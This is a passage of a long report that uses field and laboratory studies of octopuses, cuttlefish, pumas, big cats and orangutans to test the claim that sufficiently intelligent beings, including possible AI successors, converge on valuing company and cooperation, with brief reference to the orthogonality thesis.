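# Intelligent but Solitary Animals as Evidence Against Convergent Social Values

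## The claim that intelligence leads to social values, and what would count against it

Octopuses solve problems well and live mostly alone. Many cephalopods, the molluscs that include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, keep to themselves except when they gather to feed or mate, and cannibalism is common among them. Many die shortly after breeding, so the young have little chance to learn from their parents. Even so, some cephalopods use tools and adjust their hunting to their prey, and some octopuses play, according to a letter on brain evolution in Inference (2021).

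Leafcutter ants have tiny brains and live in large colonies. Together they dig nests many metres deep and farm a domesticated fungus in special chambers. This example comes from Literary Hub's *How Animal Intelligence Helps Us Speculate About the Alien Mind*, an extract from a 2021 book by the Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum.

Both animals bear on the claim, made by some writers on extraterrestrial life, ethics and artificial intelligence, that sufficiently intelligent beings of any origin tend to end up valuing company and cooperation for their own sake. This report calls it the convergence claim, after the biological term for unrelated lineages evolving similar features under similar pressures. Wings, for example, evolved separately in birds, bats, pterosaurs and insects. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021), Kershenbaum argued that social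 life also follows from general rules of evolution and so should recur on other planets, though he added that aliens with a different kind of heredity might have a completely different kind of sociality. The convergence claim goes further than this argument about behavior, because it concerns what a being wants.

### Three versions of the claim

The evolutionary version of the claim holds that high intelligence arises only in lineages that already live in groups, so any intelligent being will have inherited the motives of social ancestors. Kershenbaum came close to this view on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, where he said that social requirements probably drove human intelligence "almost exclusively", since our ancestors had to keep track of who had worked with them, who had annoyed them and whom to side with next. He limited the point to human-like intelligence and attributed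 the octopus's ability to open a jar to a different pressure, the need to solve practical problems. He also doubted that a society of clones, "like bees or termites", would develop human-like intelligence, because he thinks conflict between individuals drove its evolution. The octopus therefore counts against the broad claim that all flexible intelligence evolves in social lineages, but not against Kershenbaum's narrower claim.

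On the reasoning version of the claim, any mind that thinks well enough, however it became intelligent, will work out that company and cooperation are worth having, and will come to want them. *General purpose intelligence*, which argues against this view, summarizes it as the idea that "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". The paper's stated aim is to make people who believe this argue for it instead of assuming it. In *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a milder view from Kershenbaum's book. Kershenbaum has faith that greater intelligence would make a being less prone to fearful destruction and conquest, but a hermit who leaves the neighbours in peace would fit that description without valuing company.

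The main rival to the reasoning version is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in "The Superintelligent Will". He takes intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which means finding the means to an end. Such reasoning can serve any end, and he gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. If he is right, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so no level of intelligence guarantees social values.

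The technology version of the claim concerns civilisations. Barkow (2014), in *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, argued that any species we can talk to across space must be social and cooperative, because advanced technology depends on knowledge that builds up over generations. He thought a solitary species without culture was "highly unlikely" to accumulate enough, however clever its members. Kershenbaum similarly argued in Quanta Magazine that whoever builds a radio telescope must communicate a very large number of ideas to many fellow workers, and so needs something like language.

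This last version is the most plausible of the three, but it supports the convergence claim least. It allows for any number of highly intelligent solitary species, as long as they never build a telescope. It also leaves open why a species that builds one cooperates, since it might do so purely for the results. Barkow himself imagined a cooperative, technological species that a long struggle with a rival species had left automatically hostile to all other intelligent life. Its members would work together very well but consider peace with any other intelligent species insane.

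People ask whether intelligence leads to social values in AI successors to humanity because, if it does, we could expect those successors to care about company and cooperation even if nobody had designed them to. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* argues for a hopeful answer because complex adaptive systems tend towards cooperation, whereas on Bostrom's view the successors' goals would depend on how they were made.

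### Values, motives and ways of living together

A final value is something wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something wanted only because it helps to get something else. *Orthogonality*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the difference with two people who learn carpentry, one because she needs a table and the other because he enjoys the work. They look alike to a distant observer, but the first would stop if someone gave her a table. Similarly, a partner who cooperates for the proceeds will stop when the proceeds stop. The convergence claim is about partners who would continue to cooperate even then.

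Researchers cannot ask an octopus or an ant about its final values, but they can look for a social motive, meaning a drive to seek, stay with or help others of its kind that does not depend on a further reward. An animal shows some sign of this motive if it approaches a companion that offers no food, warmth, safety or chance to mate. A social motive is less than a considered value, but it is the closest thing to one that behaviour can reveal.

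Ways of living together come in grades, and the word "social" covers most of them.

- In a solitary species, adults mostly feed, shelter and travel alone and meet mainly to mate or fight.
- Some animals gather in large, loose crowds. *Social Brain Hypothesis*, a study of wild chimpanzees, gives the example of wildebeest, whose herds have a shifting membership and few stable relationships.
- Most monkeys and apes live in groups with a stable membership, where each animal has a history with the others.
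- In cooperative breeders, helpers assist a breeder in raising young.
- A eusocial species has overlapping generations, shared care of young, and workers that breed little or not at all. Ants and termites are the standard cases, along with some bees and wasps.

According to Inference, species in the African mole-rat family live in similar habitats, yet some are strictly solitary and others form nearly eusocial colonies.

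The grades do not measure how much thought social life takes. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, point out that cooperative breeders have tightly defined roles, with little room for individual strategy. Monkeys in a stable group have to manage different relationships with different companions, and these relationships affect who gets food and mates. Living in a baboon troop may therefore take more thought than living in a far more cooperative colony.

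Social skill does not imply a social motive. In one species of cuttlefish, a male can display a courtship pattern to a female on one side of his body while imitating a female on the other side to deceive a rival male. We can explain this deception without supposing that he enjoys the company of either animal.

### What intelligence means in an animal

In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) wrote that an animal shows intelligence when it "modifies his behaviour on the basis of valid inference from evidence". Because this definition is broad, he distinguished a low level of intelligence from a high one. At the low level, an animal expects something because similar things have happened before in similar circumstances. At the high level, it works out what will follow from a new combination of events.

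Low-level intelligence is widespread among animals. Dogs learn to sit for food, chickens learn to ride skateboards, and bees have learned to roll a small ball into a goal for sugar. Kershenbaum told Carroll that animals have been intelligent for as long as there have been animals, and that he doubted anyone could give a robust definition of intelligence much narrower than the ability to interpret the environment. Under so broad a definition, every solitary animal with a nervous system would refute the convergence claim, but its supporters could fairly reply that they meant something more by intelligence.

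Intelligence also requires flexibility. Anna Dornhaus, who studies how social insects make decisions, considers an animal more intelligent the more general its problem solving is, Universe Today reported. The useful signs are solving a problem the animal's ancestors did not face, learning from the result, and taking one step now to make a later one possible. New Caledonian crows do the last of these when they use a short stick to fetch a longer one that can reach food.

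Even so, no single scale ranks all animals. An archerfish hits an insect above the water with a jet of spit, correcting for the way light bends at the surface, and a bat predicts the path of a moth in three dimensions, but neither could do what the other does. Kershenbaum, in the Literary Hub extract, calls the idea of an IQ test for animals farcical. He also points out that if every species is simply intelligent in its own way, then people are no cleverer than jellyfish, which hardly anyone believes. Learning, memory and decision-making are part of so many clever behaviours that rough comparisons between species make sense, though fine rankings do not.

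How intelligent ants seem depends on the definition of intelligence. Kershenbaum lists a leafcutter colony's farming among his examples of different intelligences, but it scores lower by Dornhaus's standard because the skill is so specialised.

### The social brain hypothesis

The best-known scientific reason to connect intelligence with company is the social brain hypothesis, which holds that large brains evolved mainly to handle the demands of group life. Alison Jolly proposed an early form of it in 1966, drawing on her observations of lemurs, and Humphrey argued for it more fully ten years later. He noted that the practical skills of wild apes seem to need little invention. A researcher who tried to fish for termites as chimpanzees do could not work out beforehand which probe to use or where to insert it, and had to learn by trial and error and by copying an experienced chimpanzee. Companions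 are harder to deal with because they react, and Humphrey compared dealing with them to chess, in which each move changes the problem. Since group members compete and also breed with one another, any inherited gain in cunning spreads and raises the standard that everyone has to meet. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* recounts how Robin Dunbar added measurements in the 1990s, showing that monkey and ape species with larger typical groups have a larger share of their brain made up of neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain.

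All this supports the evolutionary version of the convergence claim, at least for primates. We would need comparisons across many more kinds of animal to know how far it applies beyond them. Even within the primates it has competitors, as Shultz and Dunbar list it as one of five main explanations for large brains, alongside others that start from diet, energy supply, political manoeuvring and learning from others. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, grant that all the hypotheses have sound evidence behind them, and propose sorting the factors into causes of large brains, consequences of them, and constraints on them.

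The hypothesis does not entail the reasoning version. Even if group life did produce the primate intellect, on Humphrey's account it selected for the ability to calculate what others will do, partly to keep the group together and partly to exploit and outmanoeuvre its members. A creature can have that ability in full without caring for anybody. Primates do also care for one another, but if group life produced both their intelligence and their attachment, a mind that became intelligent some other way would have no particular reason to share that attachment. Intelligence and attachment may also draw on different parts of the brain. *Influencing cognitive performance via social interactions* attributes basic social interaction mostly to evolutionarily older structures and says that it needs little cognitive skill.

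### What a counterexample can show

One true counterexample refutes the convergence claim if it means that intelligent beings *always* acquire social values. If it means that they *usually* do, one counterexample is almost no evidence against it, and testing the claim requires counting independent cases. Ten related species of clever, sociable monkey may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, which would make them closer to one case than ten. The octopus is valuable evidence partly because its intelligence evolved separately from ours. Its line split from ours more than 500 million years ago, according to the estimate in Inference.

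Ants add a second kind of evidence because they are social without being highly intelligent. Together with intelligent but solitary animals, they form a double dissociation, in which each trait occurs without the other. This shows that neither trait requires the other.

| | Lives mostly alone | Lives in lasting groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Solves new problems flexibly** | Octopus | Chimpanzee |
| **Shows little flexible problem solving** | Jellyfish | Leafcutter ant |

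Octopuses are intelligent but solitary, so intelligence does not require social life. Ants also suggest that animals can cooperate closely without much intelligence. These classifications are rough, and the ant's is the most open to dispute because some of its relatives learn well.

Intelligence and sociality can be correlated even if each occurs without the other, a pattern called a double dissociation. In a hypothetical sample of 100 species, 50 are intelligent, of which 40 are social and 10 solitary. Of the 50 less intelligent species, 10 are social and 40 solitary. Neither trait requires the other, but an intelligent species in this sample is four times as likely to be social as a less intelligent one, and a prediction that the next intelligent species will be social would usually be correct.

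The word "sufficiently" creates a further difficulty, because a defender of the convergence claim can always reply that an octopus is not intelligent enough for the effect to appear. This reply is fair if the defender names the required level in advance. If the defender raises it each time someone finds an intelligent solitary animal, no animal could ever count against the claim. If the required level is human intelligence, humans are the only species on Earth that qualifies. Humans happen to be social, but one species cannot show that intelligence and sociality go together anywhere else.

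The table also sorts animals by how they live, while the claim is about what they want. A solitary animal might have a social motive that its habitat gives it no chance to act on, and a social animal might tolerate company for safety. So the octopus's cell tests the broad evolutionary version fairly directly, but the reasoning version only indirectly, since no one supposes that an octopus has thought about how to live and chosen solitude. It barely tests the technology version, because no solitary animal has built a telescope, as Barkow would expect.

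## Field observation of how clever solitary animals live

The octopus counts against the convergence claim only if it really lives alone. Since 2011, seabed cameras have recorded octopuses living side by side, and tracking collars have shown that pumas, long regarded as solitary, regularly eat together. How far these meetings weaken the case against convergence depends on why the animals meet. They may be drawn to each other (affiliation), they may put up with each other because both want the same food or shelter (tolerance), or one may profit from what the other does (use). Only affiliation is a sign of a social motive, and it can look much like tolerance on film.

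### A short life without an upbringing

Octopuses live short lives, so they have little time to get to know their neighbours. In *Grow Smart and Die Young*, Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019) put the typical cephalopod lifespan at six months to two years, compared with more than 15 years for crows and their relatives and more than 40 for apes. They found no long-term bonds or parental care in cephalopods.

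Most octopuses breed during a single period and then decline. In shallow-water species, the female usually begins to decline soon after laying her eggs and dies around the time they hatch, according to *Behavior and Body Patterns of the Larger Pacific Striped Octopus* (Caldwell, Ross and colleagues, 2015).

Before her eggs hatch, however, an octopus mother does a great deal for them. Caldwell and colleagues watched captive females run their arm tips through their eggs, presumably to keep them clean. Females that began to decline while tending eggs ate less and less and shrank, but never stopped tending them. They died four to six weeks after laying the last ones. This care helps others of her kind and brings the mother no further reward, so it fits the definition of a social motive. But it involves no company, because the eggs cannot respond and the hatchlings leave for open water.

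Amodio and colleagues attribute octopuses' short lives to the loss of their ancestors' protective shell around 275 million years ago. Soft-bodied animals were easier to eat, and under such heavy predation a long, slow life could not evolve. Losing the shell also opened up new habitats, where the difficulties favoured intelligence. If this account is right, octopuses became intelligent under conditions that also gave them little opportunity for lasting relationships. A defender of the convergence claim could then argue that a longer-lived octopus would have become more sociable. Octopuses cannot be used to test that argument, but pumas can be used to test it partially, because they live for years beside the same neighbours.

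Cannibalism is a further obstacle to living together. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, searched the literature on 79 cephalopod species and found at least occasional cannibalism in 21 of them. For most of the others they found no data either way, so 21 is a minimum and a poor guide to how common cannibalism is. An earlier review that they cite covered a wider set of species, counted 34 cannibals and linked the behaviour to crowding, body size, stress and prey supply.

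Captivity may exaggerate cannibalism in octopuses. *A behavioral and genetic study of multiple paternity* reports that *Octopus oliveri*, a Pacific species, ate its own kind in a large communal tank but never during controlled mating trials. Cannibalism makes every approach by a larger neighbour dangerous, but it does not prove that a species lacks social motives, since chimpanzees sometimes kill and eat infants of their own species.

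Basava and colleagues also classified their 79 species as solitary or gregarious. Of these, 54 were squid and cuttlefish, some of which swim in schools. The other 25 were octopuses and their close relatives, and none of them counted as gregarious. When the researchers added a middle category for animals that tolerate company, they put 11 species in it, including octopuses of the genus *Abdopus* that gather or pair up in the wild.

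### Octopuses at close quarters

The best-studied dense group of octopuses lives 17 metres down in Jervis Bay, Australia. The site is one of two in the bay where the gloomy octopus, *Octopus tetricus*, lives at high density. Food is plentiful there, but suitable shelter seems to be scarce outside the site, so the octopuses make their dens close together.

*In the line of fire* (Godfrey-Smith, Scheel and colleagues, 2022) reports a detailed analysis of 21 hours and 7 minutes of film, taken in January 2015 by cameras left on tripods at the site. About ten octopuses were present, four to eight of them in view at a time. They interacted 1,543 times, or about 73 times an hour. Some interactions were fights or matings. In others, one octopus reached out an arm and its neighbour changed colour, ducked, retreated or reached back. One especially active male interfered with others as they arrived and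 left. Earlier work at the site had found that darker body colours went with more aggressive behaviour.

These octopuses also throw things. An octopus gathers shells, silt or algae in its arms, brings its siphon (the tube it jets water through) under the web between them, and blasts the material away. The researchers counted 102 throws in the 2015 film, and 17 of them hit another octopus. About half of all throws came within two minutes after an interaction. Most of the rest happened while an octopus was cleaning its den or clearing away a meal.

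The hits could be accidents, since an octopus that cleans its den while facing a neighbour will sometimes cover that neighbour in silt. Godfrey-Smith and colleagues found that this explanation did not fit everything they saw. Octopuses usually throw from between their two front arms, and 11 of 84 such throws hit another animal, compared with 6 of 14 throws from a different position. Throws after an interaction were also more forceful and more often consisted of silt.

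In film from December 2016, one female threw material ten times in under four hours, and five throws hit a male in the next den who had repeatedly tried to mate with her. He ducked four times, the first two after she had released the material and the last two while she was still preparing to throw.

If the throws are aimed, these octopuses can target a particular neighbour and anticipate what a neighbour will do. Those are social skills, but they don't suggest that the octopuses like each other's company. They share the site because they need the dens, and much of what they do there keeps others at a distance. They do tolerate a good deal from their neighbours, as the researchers did not see an octopus that had been hit throw back or start a fight. Familiarity does not seem to draw octopuses together either. Caldwell and colleagues cite work on the common octopus in which familiar animals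 fought less but avoided each other more.

The larger Pacific striped octopus is a better candidate for affiliation. Early reports described groups of up to 40, with dens less than a metre apart and some pairs sharing a den. Between 2012 and 2014, Caldwell and colleagues kept 24 adults, all from one site in Nicaragua, and allowed four male-female pairs to share a tank. One of the four pairs sometimes shared a den, on at least four occasions for more than three days in a row. Each animal sat at its own opening, and the pair mated daily.

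This pair also ate together. The female would catch prey, and the male would approach until they were beak to beak with it between them. They held this position for five to ten minutes, with the suckers of several arms lined up. Both seemed to be eating, though the researchers could not confirm this without examining their stomach contents. The pair never mated during these meals, so the sharing was not simply a step in copulation.

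One pair is very little evidence, however. The other three pairs did not share a den, and neither did a group of two females and one male. The pair that shared a den were also mates, and staying near a female that continues to mate for months helps a male father young. In *Abdopus aculeatus*, another octopus that lives in groups, pairs can last up to two weeks. *Breaking Boundaries* lists the males as an example of mate guarding, in which a male persistently follows a female. The striped octopus may form real attachments, but nobody has yet designed a study to test this.

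### Hunting with fish

The day octopus, *Octopus cyanea*, hunts with fish. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) describes 13 hunts filmed by two divers, who spent a combined 120 hours underwater, mostly off Eilat in Israel. Each group consisted of one octopus and several fish of different species. The researchers used the film to reconstruct the animals' paths in three dimensions. When one animal moved off, they recorded whether others followed or whether it turned back because its companion stayed put.

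Goatfish, which search the seabed for prey, started most of the group's movement. The octopus was the animal most likely to hold the group back by staying where it was, so in effect it decided whether the group followed the goatfish to a new place to search. The fish benefit from hunting with the octopus because it can reach into crevices and flush out prey that they cannot get at.

The octopus also seems to benefit from hunting with fish. An octopus hunting alone spread its web over rocks and corals about 7.6 times in 100 seconds, for under 5 seconds each time. With blue goatfish in the group, it did so about 2.4 times, for nearly 14 seconds each. The researchers could not see what it caught under the web, so in a separate experiment they placed baited and empty structures near octopuses. The octopuses covered the baited ones for longer, which suggests that a long search usually means food.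 Fish had already attacked around 95 per cent of the structures the octopuses covered.

Octopuses also punched fish, mainly blacktip groupers, which mostly wait for others to find prey. They punched less when blue goatfish were present and when the group covered more ground. Smithsonian Magazine described the punching as driving off freeloaders. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the film cannot show what the octopus expects a punch to achieve.

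The day octopus uses the fish it hunts with, and they apparently use it too. Böker (2024), in *Unlocking the secrets of multispecies hunting*, quotes an explanation that the partners share prey only in the sense that sometimes the octopus catches it and sometimes a fish does. This matters for the convergence claim because most animals that interact in complex ways with other species already have complex social lives among their own, but the day octopus, as Sampaio and colleagues point out, does not. It still coordinates with its partners and regulates their behaviour, and its cooperation looks entirely instrumental.

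### Pumas at the carcass

Most land carnivores live alone. *Adaptive social strategies in a solitary carnivore* (Elbroch, Levy and colleagues, 2017) counts 179 of 247 species as solitary. Among wild cats, the exceptions are lions and cheetahs, and UC Davis' *Pumas Are More Social Than Previously Thought* links the others' solitary habits to complex habitats where predators compete for dispersed prey. Pumas can keep track of one another without meeting. *Evaluating the responses of a territorial solitary carnivore* reports 299 "community scrapes" in California's Santa Cruz Mountains. These are places where pumas leave scent marks for others to find.

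Elbroch and colleagues followed 13 pumas, four males and nine females, in northwest Wyoming from 2012 to 2015, using GPS collars and motion-triggered cameras. When one puma visited another's kill and both fed there, they counted the visit as tolerated. They recorded 81 cases, which lasted 25 hours on average and 121 hours at the longest. Every puma took part, and Scientific American reports that pumas met a different individual every 10 to 12 days.

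The researchers then tested what predicted tolerance between pumas. The odds that a puma tolerated another were 7.7 times as high if the other had tolerated it, even after accounting for how much their territories overlapped. The odds that two pumas tolerated each other were 2.5 times as high if both tolerated the same third puma. Relatedness did not predict tolerance, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out some effect.

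The exchange was uneven. One territorial male fed at others' kills 18 times and tolerated visitors at his own only twice, while one female tolerated visitors 20 times and was tolerated at others' kills 3 times. Elbroch and colleagues raised the possibility that males were cheating females, but suspected that females gained something else, such as a stable setting in which to breed.

This apparent cooperation gives little reason to think that pumas want company. In winter these pumas ate almost nothing but elk, and an elk is more than one puma can easily finish. A puma loses little by sharing the carcass, while fighting over it can cause injury, and if the favour is returned, the puma may avoid a dangerous hunt later. Meetings usually began with flattened ears, hisses and growls before the animals settled down to eat together or in turns. The researchers also looked for meetings at kills,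 so the animals always had food as a reason to be there. Even the reciprocity could have a simple basis, since two neighbours that have learned they can eat near each other safely may continue to do so without either keeping count.

Pumas live long enough, and in stable enough territories, to meet the same neighbours repeatedly, and they seem to cooperate more under those conditions. This gives some support to the idea that a longer-lived octopus would treat its neighbours differently. But the pumas developed cooperation that benefits the cooperators themselves, which is not enough to support the convergence claim.

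Elbroch and colleagues note that other solitary carnivores (tigers, jaguars, wolverines and brown bears) also gather at large kills made by others of their species. For bears, this is weak evidence about motives, because a large carcass would attract them whether or not they cared about company. *Rethinking solitude* (Branney, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) uses five decades of data to report social tolerance in another cat traditionally considered solitary.

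### Mothers and young

The clearest signs of affiliation in solitary mammals occur within families. Wild male tigers occasionally spend time with a female and her cubs, lick the cubs and share kills with them, according to *Exploration of Social Proximity and Behavior in Captive Malayan Tigers*. Camera traps in Russia first recorded an adult male Amur tiger accompanying a female and cubs in 2015. Males gain no food by licking cubs, so tolerance at a carcass does not explain the licking, though an interest in their own offspring might.

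In Yala National Park in Sri Lanka, a leopard cub's aunt adopted it, and an unrelated female with no earlier connection to the cub later took over its care. Silva, Wattegedera and colleagues (2025) followed events in the park for two years and five months and describe them in *A Leopard Cub (Panthera pardus kotiya) Adopted by Kin and Non‐Kin Leopardesses*. The case involves only one cub, and they regard it as remarkable. Because the second female was not helping a relative, the most likely explanation is that her drive to care for cubs responded to one that was not hers.

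That drive limits how solitary any mammal can be. All mammals feed their young on milk, so each one begins life with a mother that feeds and protects it, and females must be willing to do the same to raise young of their own. Brown bear cubs stay with their mother for well over a year. Adult raccoons mostly forage alone, but females raise their young, and males in some places form loose groups. No mammal is therefore an example of an intelligent animal without any social motive. A bear or a leopard can at most show that intelligence and strong attachment to one's young do not lead to a general liking for company.

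Young orangutans depend on their mothers more than the young of any other animal considered here. Adults forage mostly alone, but a young orangutan spends years with its mother and learns from her what to eat and how to get it. Adults also take some interest in one another. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports that researchers have documented food sharing between adults in all ape species, including orangutans. This sharing is mostly passive, and in chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans one animal actively hands food to another in only about 1 to 4 per cent of cases.

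Orangutans are also weak evidence against the evolutionary version of the convergence claim because they belong to a family of mostly social apes and may have inherited much of their intelligence from ancestors that lived in groups. A defender of the claim could accept that orangutans live apart today and still say that social life made them clever. That defense does not work for the octopus, since nothing suggests that its ancestors lived in stable groups.

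### How strong a case each animal makes

This ranking puts first the animals that spend the least of their lives staying with or helping others of their kind.

| Rank | Animal | Contact with its own kind | What the contact suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day octopus | Mostly mating and fighting; hunts with fish | Use of other species |
| 2 | Gloomy octopus | Crowded dens where shelter is scarce | Tolerance, with frequent aggression |
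| 3 | Larger Pacific striped octopus | Wild groups; one captive pair shared a den and food | Possible affiliation between mates |
| 4 | Bears, tigers and leopards | Mothers with young; some gatherings at kills | Family attachment, otherwise tolerance |
| 5 | Puma | Mothers with young; repeated meetings at kills | Family attachment and reciprocal tolerance |
| 6 | Raccoon | Mothers with young; loose company among some males | Family attachment, perhaps some affiliation |
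| 7 | Orangutan | Years with the mother; some food sharing between adults | Strong family attachment, some sharing beyond it |

The gap between the octopuses and the mammals is the most certain part of this ranking, because it depends on whether mother and young live together. The order within each group is much less certain. Pumas may rank below tigers only because researchers collared more of them and put cameras at their kills. The order of the octopuses could also change. *Breaking Boundaries* notes that most knowledge of their reproduction comes from laboratories or accessible shallow-water species, and that field data on nocturnal species are scarce.

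Field observation is good at showing which animals meet, how often, and what else was there to attract them. It has already corrected the belief that pumas meet only to mate or fight. It is much weaker at showing motives, because wild animals usually meet where there is also a den, a carcass or a chance to mate, and an observer cannot take these away to see whether the animals would still stay together. Testing that requires an experiment in which company is the only attraction.

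Solitude is equally hard to interpret, since scattered prey can keep apart animals that would like company. The crowded octopuses of Jervis Bay are more informative than isolated ones because they had neighbours within reach all day. The film shows them grappling, mating, threatening and throwing silt, but the researchers reported nothing like the grooming or huddling that many social mammals use to maintain relationships. This is some evidence that gloomy octopuses lack the desire for company, and not only the opportunity. However, two octopuses resting in neighbouring dens would look the same on film whether or not they valued being close.

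## Laboratory tests of problem solving in solitary animals

A solitary animal is evidence against the convergence claim only if it is also intelligent. Film of wild animals is a poor guide to intelligence, because an octopus that reaches into a crevice may be solving a problem or repeating a routine. In a laboratory, researchers can give the animal an unfamiliar problem, change it once the animal has mastered it, and see how quickly the animal adjusts. They can also keep the animal away from others of its species so that it has none to copy.

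With mammals, researchers can also give the same problem to solitary and social species. If group life makes animals clever, the solitary species should do badly. Two teams tested this with puzzle boxes and published their results in 2016. One found no advantage for social species, and the other found a clear one.

### The push-or-pull puzzle

An octopus that has grabbed an object tends to hold on and pull hard. *Pull or Push?* (Richter, Hochner and Kuba, 2016) describes a puzzle in which this habit fails. The researchers taught seven common octopuses (*Octopus vulgaris*) from the Israeli coast to open an L-shaped container with a piece of shrimp hidden inside. They then closed off part of the tank with a clear wall that had a hole just big enough for the container. They placed one leg of the L in the hole, with the other pointing upwards on the far side. Pulling alone would jam the container,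 so the octopus had to ease off and lever the corner through the hole to get the food.

After an octopus had mastered this, the researchers changed the task in three steps. They swapped the clear wall for an opaque one, then turned the container so that its outer leg pointed down, and finally varied its position at random from trial to trial. An octopus had to succeed in at least 80 per cent of its trials on three consecutive days with the clear wall, and again with the opaque one, before moving on.

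All seven octopuses passed every stage and failed only 240 of 1,469 trials. Most slowed down on the first trial after each change and then recovered. Five reached the 80 per cent mark on the first day after the researchers turned the container over, and six did so on the first day of random positions. Overall, the octopuses did about equally well with all four positions.

It is less clear what the octopuses understood. Richter and colleagues argue that they did not rely on trial and error throughout, because different changes slowed down different individuals, but consider trial and error very likely in the last stage. An octopus can pass that stage without knowing the container's shape, by pushing it in every direction until it comes free. That would fall short of Humphrey's high level of intelligence, but it would still be flexible behaviour, since the octopuses coped at once with positions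 they had never practised.

The octopuses could not have learned much about the container by touch alone. In earlier experiments that Richter and colleagues cite, octopuses could distinguish surface profiles by touch but not the shape or orientation of objects. Researchers had also questioned how closely an octopus can control its arms. About two-thirds of its nerve cells lie outside the central brain, according to Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022) in *Cephalopod Behavior*. Some researchers have suggested that the brain receives no information about where the arms are. More recent findings suggest that octopuses can at least use sight to guide an arm, which helps to explain why two of the seven took longer once the wall was opaque.

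The experiment has some limits. The researchers chose octopuses that were healthy and fed readily in captivity, so these seven may have been better than average. They also designed the task around things octopuses already do, such as seizing and handling objects. In a much older experiment, octopuses failed to learn to pull a lever for food. A single failure like this is weak evidence of low intelligence, because the lever may have been a poor fit for an animal with eight soft arms.

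### Curiosity without company

Octopuses differ widely on such tasks. One of the seven learned to open the container in four days but needed 24 to master the hole, while another took 16 days just to learn to open the container. *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance* (Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues, 2023) looks for the causes of such differences in records of 54 common octopuses from the Bay of Naples. Researchers had given each octopus a clear box with a live crab inside and three plugs, which it could open by pulling, screwing or sliding. In separate tests, they had recorded how it reacted to unfamiliar objects, such as a metal cross beside a crab, and how fast it learned to avoid a ball that gave it a mild electric shock.

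Octopuses that were more attracted to new things approached the box sooner and were more likely to get the crab, though the link with success was only just statistically significant. They did not open the box any faster. Opening speed depended more on learning, as the octopuses that had quickly learned to avoid the ball also tended to open the box quickly. The octopuses had watched a trained octopus open a different box a few days before, so they already had some experience relevant to the task.

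Octopuses show that an animal can be curious without being social. This matters because a defender of the convergence claim could argue that intelligent beings are curious, and that curious beings will take an interest in others and come to value their company. Richter and colleagues describe octopuses as typically very curious and quick to pounce on new moving objects, and they list play among the few mental abilities that researchers have studied in octopuses. Octopuses explore and play with objects without a companion, and the octopuses living close together in Jervis Bay mostly kept each other at a distance.

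Some of what looks like curiosity in octopuses may be a search for food, since their prey hides in shells and crevices. They also tend to lose interest quickly in an object once they have explored it and found nothing to eat. Such curiosity would be partly instrumental, and therefore weaker evidence of what an intelligent animal wants for its own sake. Play is harder to explain this way because a toy offers no food, although Ponte and colleagues warn that observers of cephalopods sometimes read human motives into what they see.

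Curious octopuses in the Naples sample also learned somewhat more from watching another octopus, but this does not show that they wanted its company. They may have been interested in the box it was opening.

### Waiting for better food

Group life might also favour self-control. IFLScience's *Cuttlefish have the self-control to pass the marshmallow test unlike some toddlers* points out that an animal that lives with others often has to give up something now so that a partner will repay it later. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021) gave cuttlefish an adapted version of the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can have one marshmallow immediately or two after a wait. Before 2021, only great apes, parrots and members of the crow family had passed this kind of test.

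The cuttlefish first learned that they could get food from one chamber at once and from another only after a delay. The researchers then put crab in the first chamber and shrimp, which the cuttlefish preferred, in the second. A cuttlefish that took the crab lost the shrimp. Six juveniles took part, and Smithsonian Magazine reported that some waited 50 to 130 seconds. According to the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*, two more refused to take part. For comparison, Schnell and colleagues write that some species can wait only a few seconds, while large-brained vertebrates can wait up to several minutes.

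The researchers also trained the cuttlefish to connect a reward with one of two signals, then switched the reward to the other signal. The cuttlefish that had waited longest for shrimp were also the best learners. This is weak evidence, because one or two of the six animals could produce the whole pattern. Schnell said that researchers would need other tests, such as tests of spatial memory, to connect self-control with intelligence, according to Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*.

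The cuttlefish's waiting matters more to the convergence claim than its link with learning. Cephalopods form no long-term bonds, so a cuttlefish has no lasting partner who could reward its patience. In Marine Biological Laboratory's *Fast-learning cuttlefish pass snacking test*, the researchers speculate that cuttlefish became able to wait because this helps them choose better food. If so, a solitary hunter can develop the same restraint that a social animal uses to cooperate, and restraint would not indicate that an animal has, or will develop, concern for others.

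A much larger experiment also found little connection between self-control and group life. MacLean and colleagues gave two tests to 567 animals of 36 species. In one, an animal learned to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in from the side. The cylinder was then replaced with a transparent one, and the animal had to reach in from the side again instead of grabbing at the food it could now see. Species with larger brains in absolute terms did best, and the size of a species' social groups did not strongly predict its performance. *The comparative science of “self-control”* summarizes this work and criticizes the idea that it explains how self-control evolved.

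### Puzzle boxes in nine zoos

Octopuses have no close relatives that live in lasting groups, so researchers cannot use them to test whether social species solve puzzles better than solitary ones. They can make this comparison in Carnivora, the order of mammals that includes cats, dogs and bears. Some of its species, such as black bears and wolverines, live alone, while others live in groups, such as banded mongooses, whose groups average about 24 animals.

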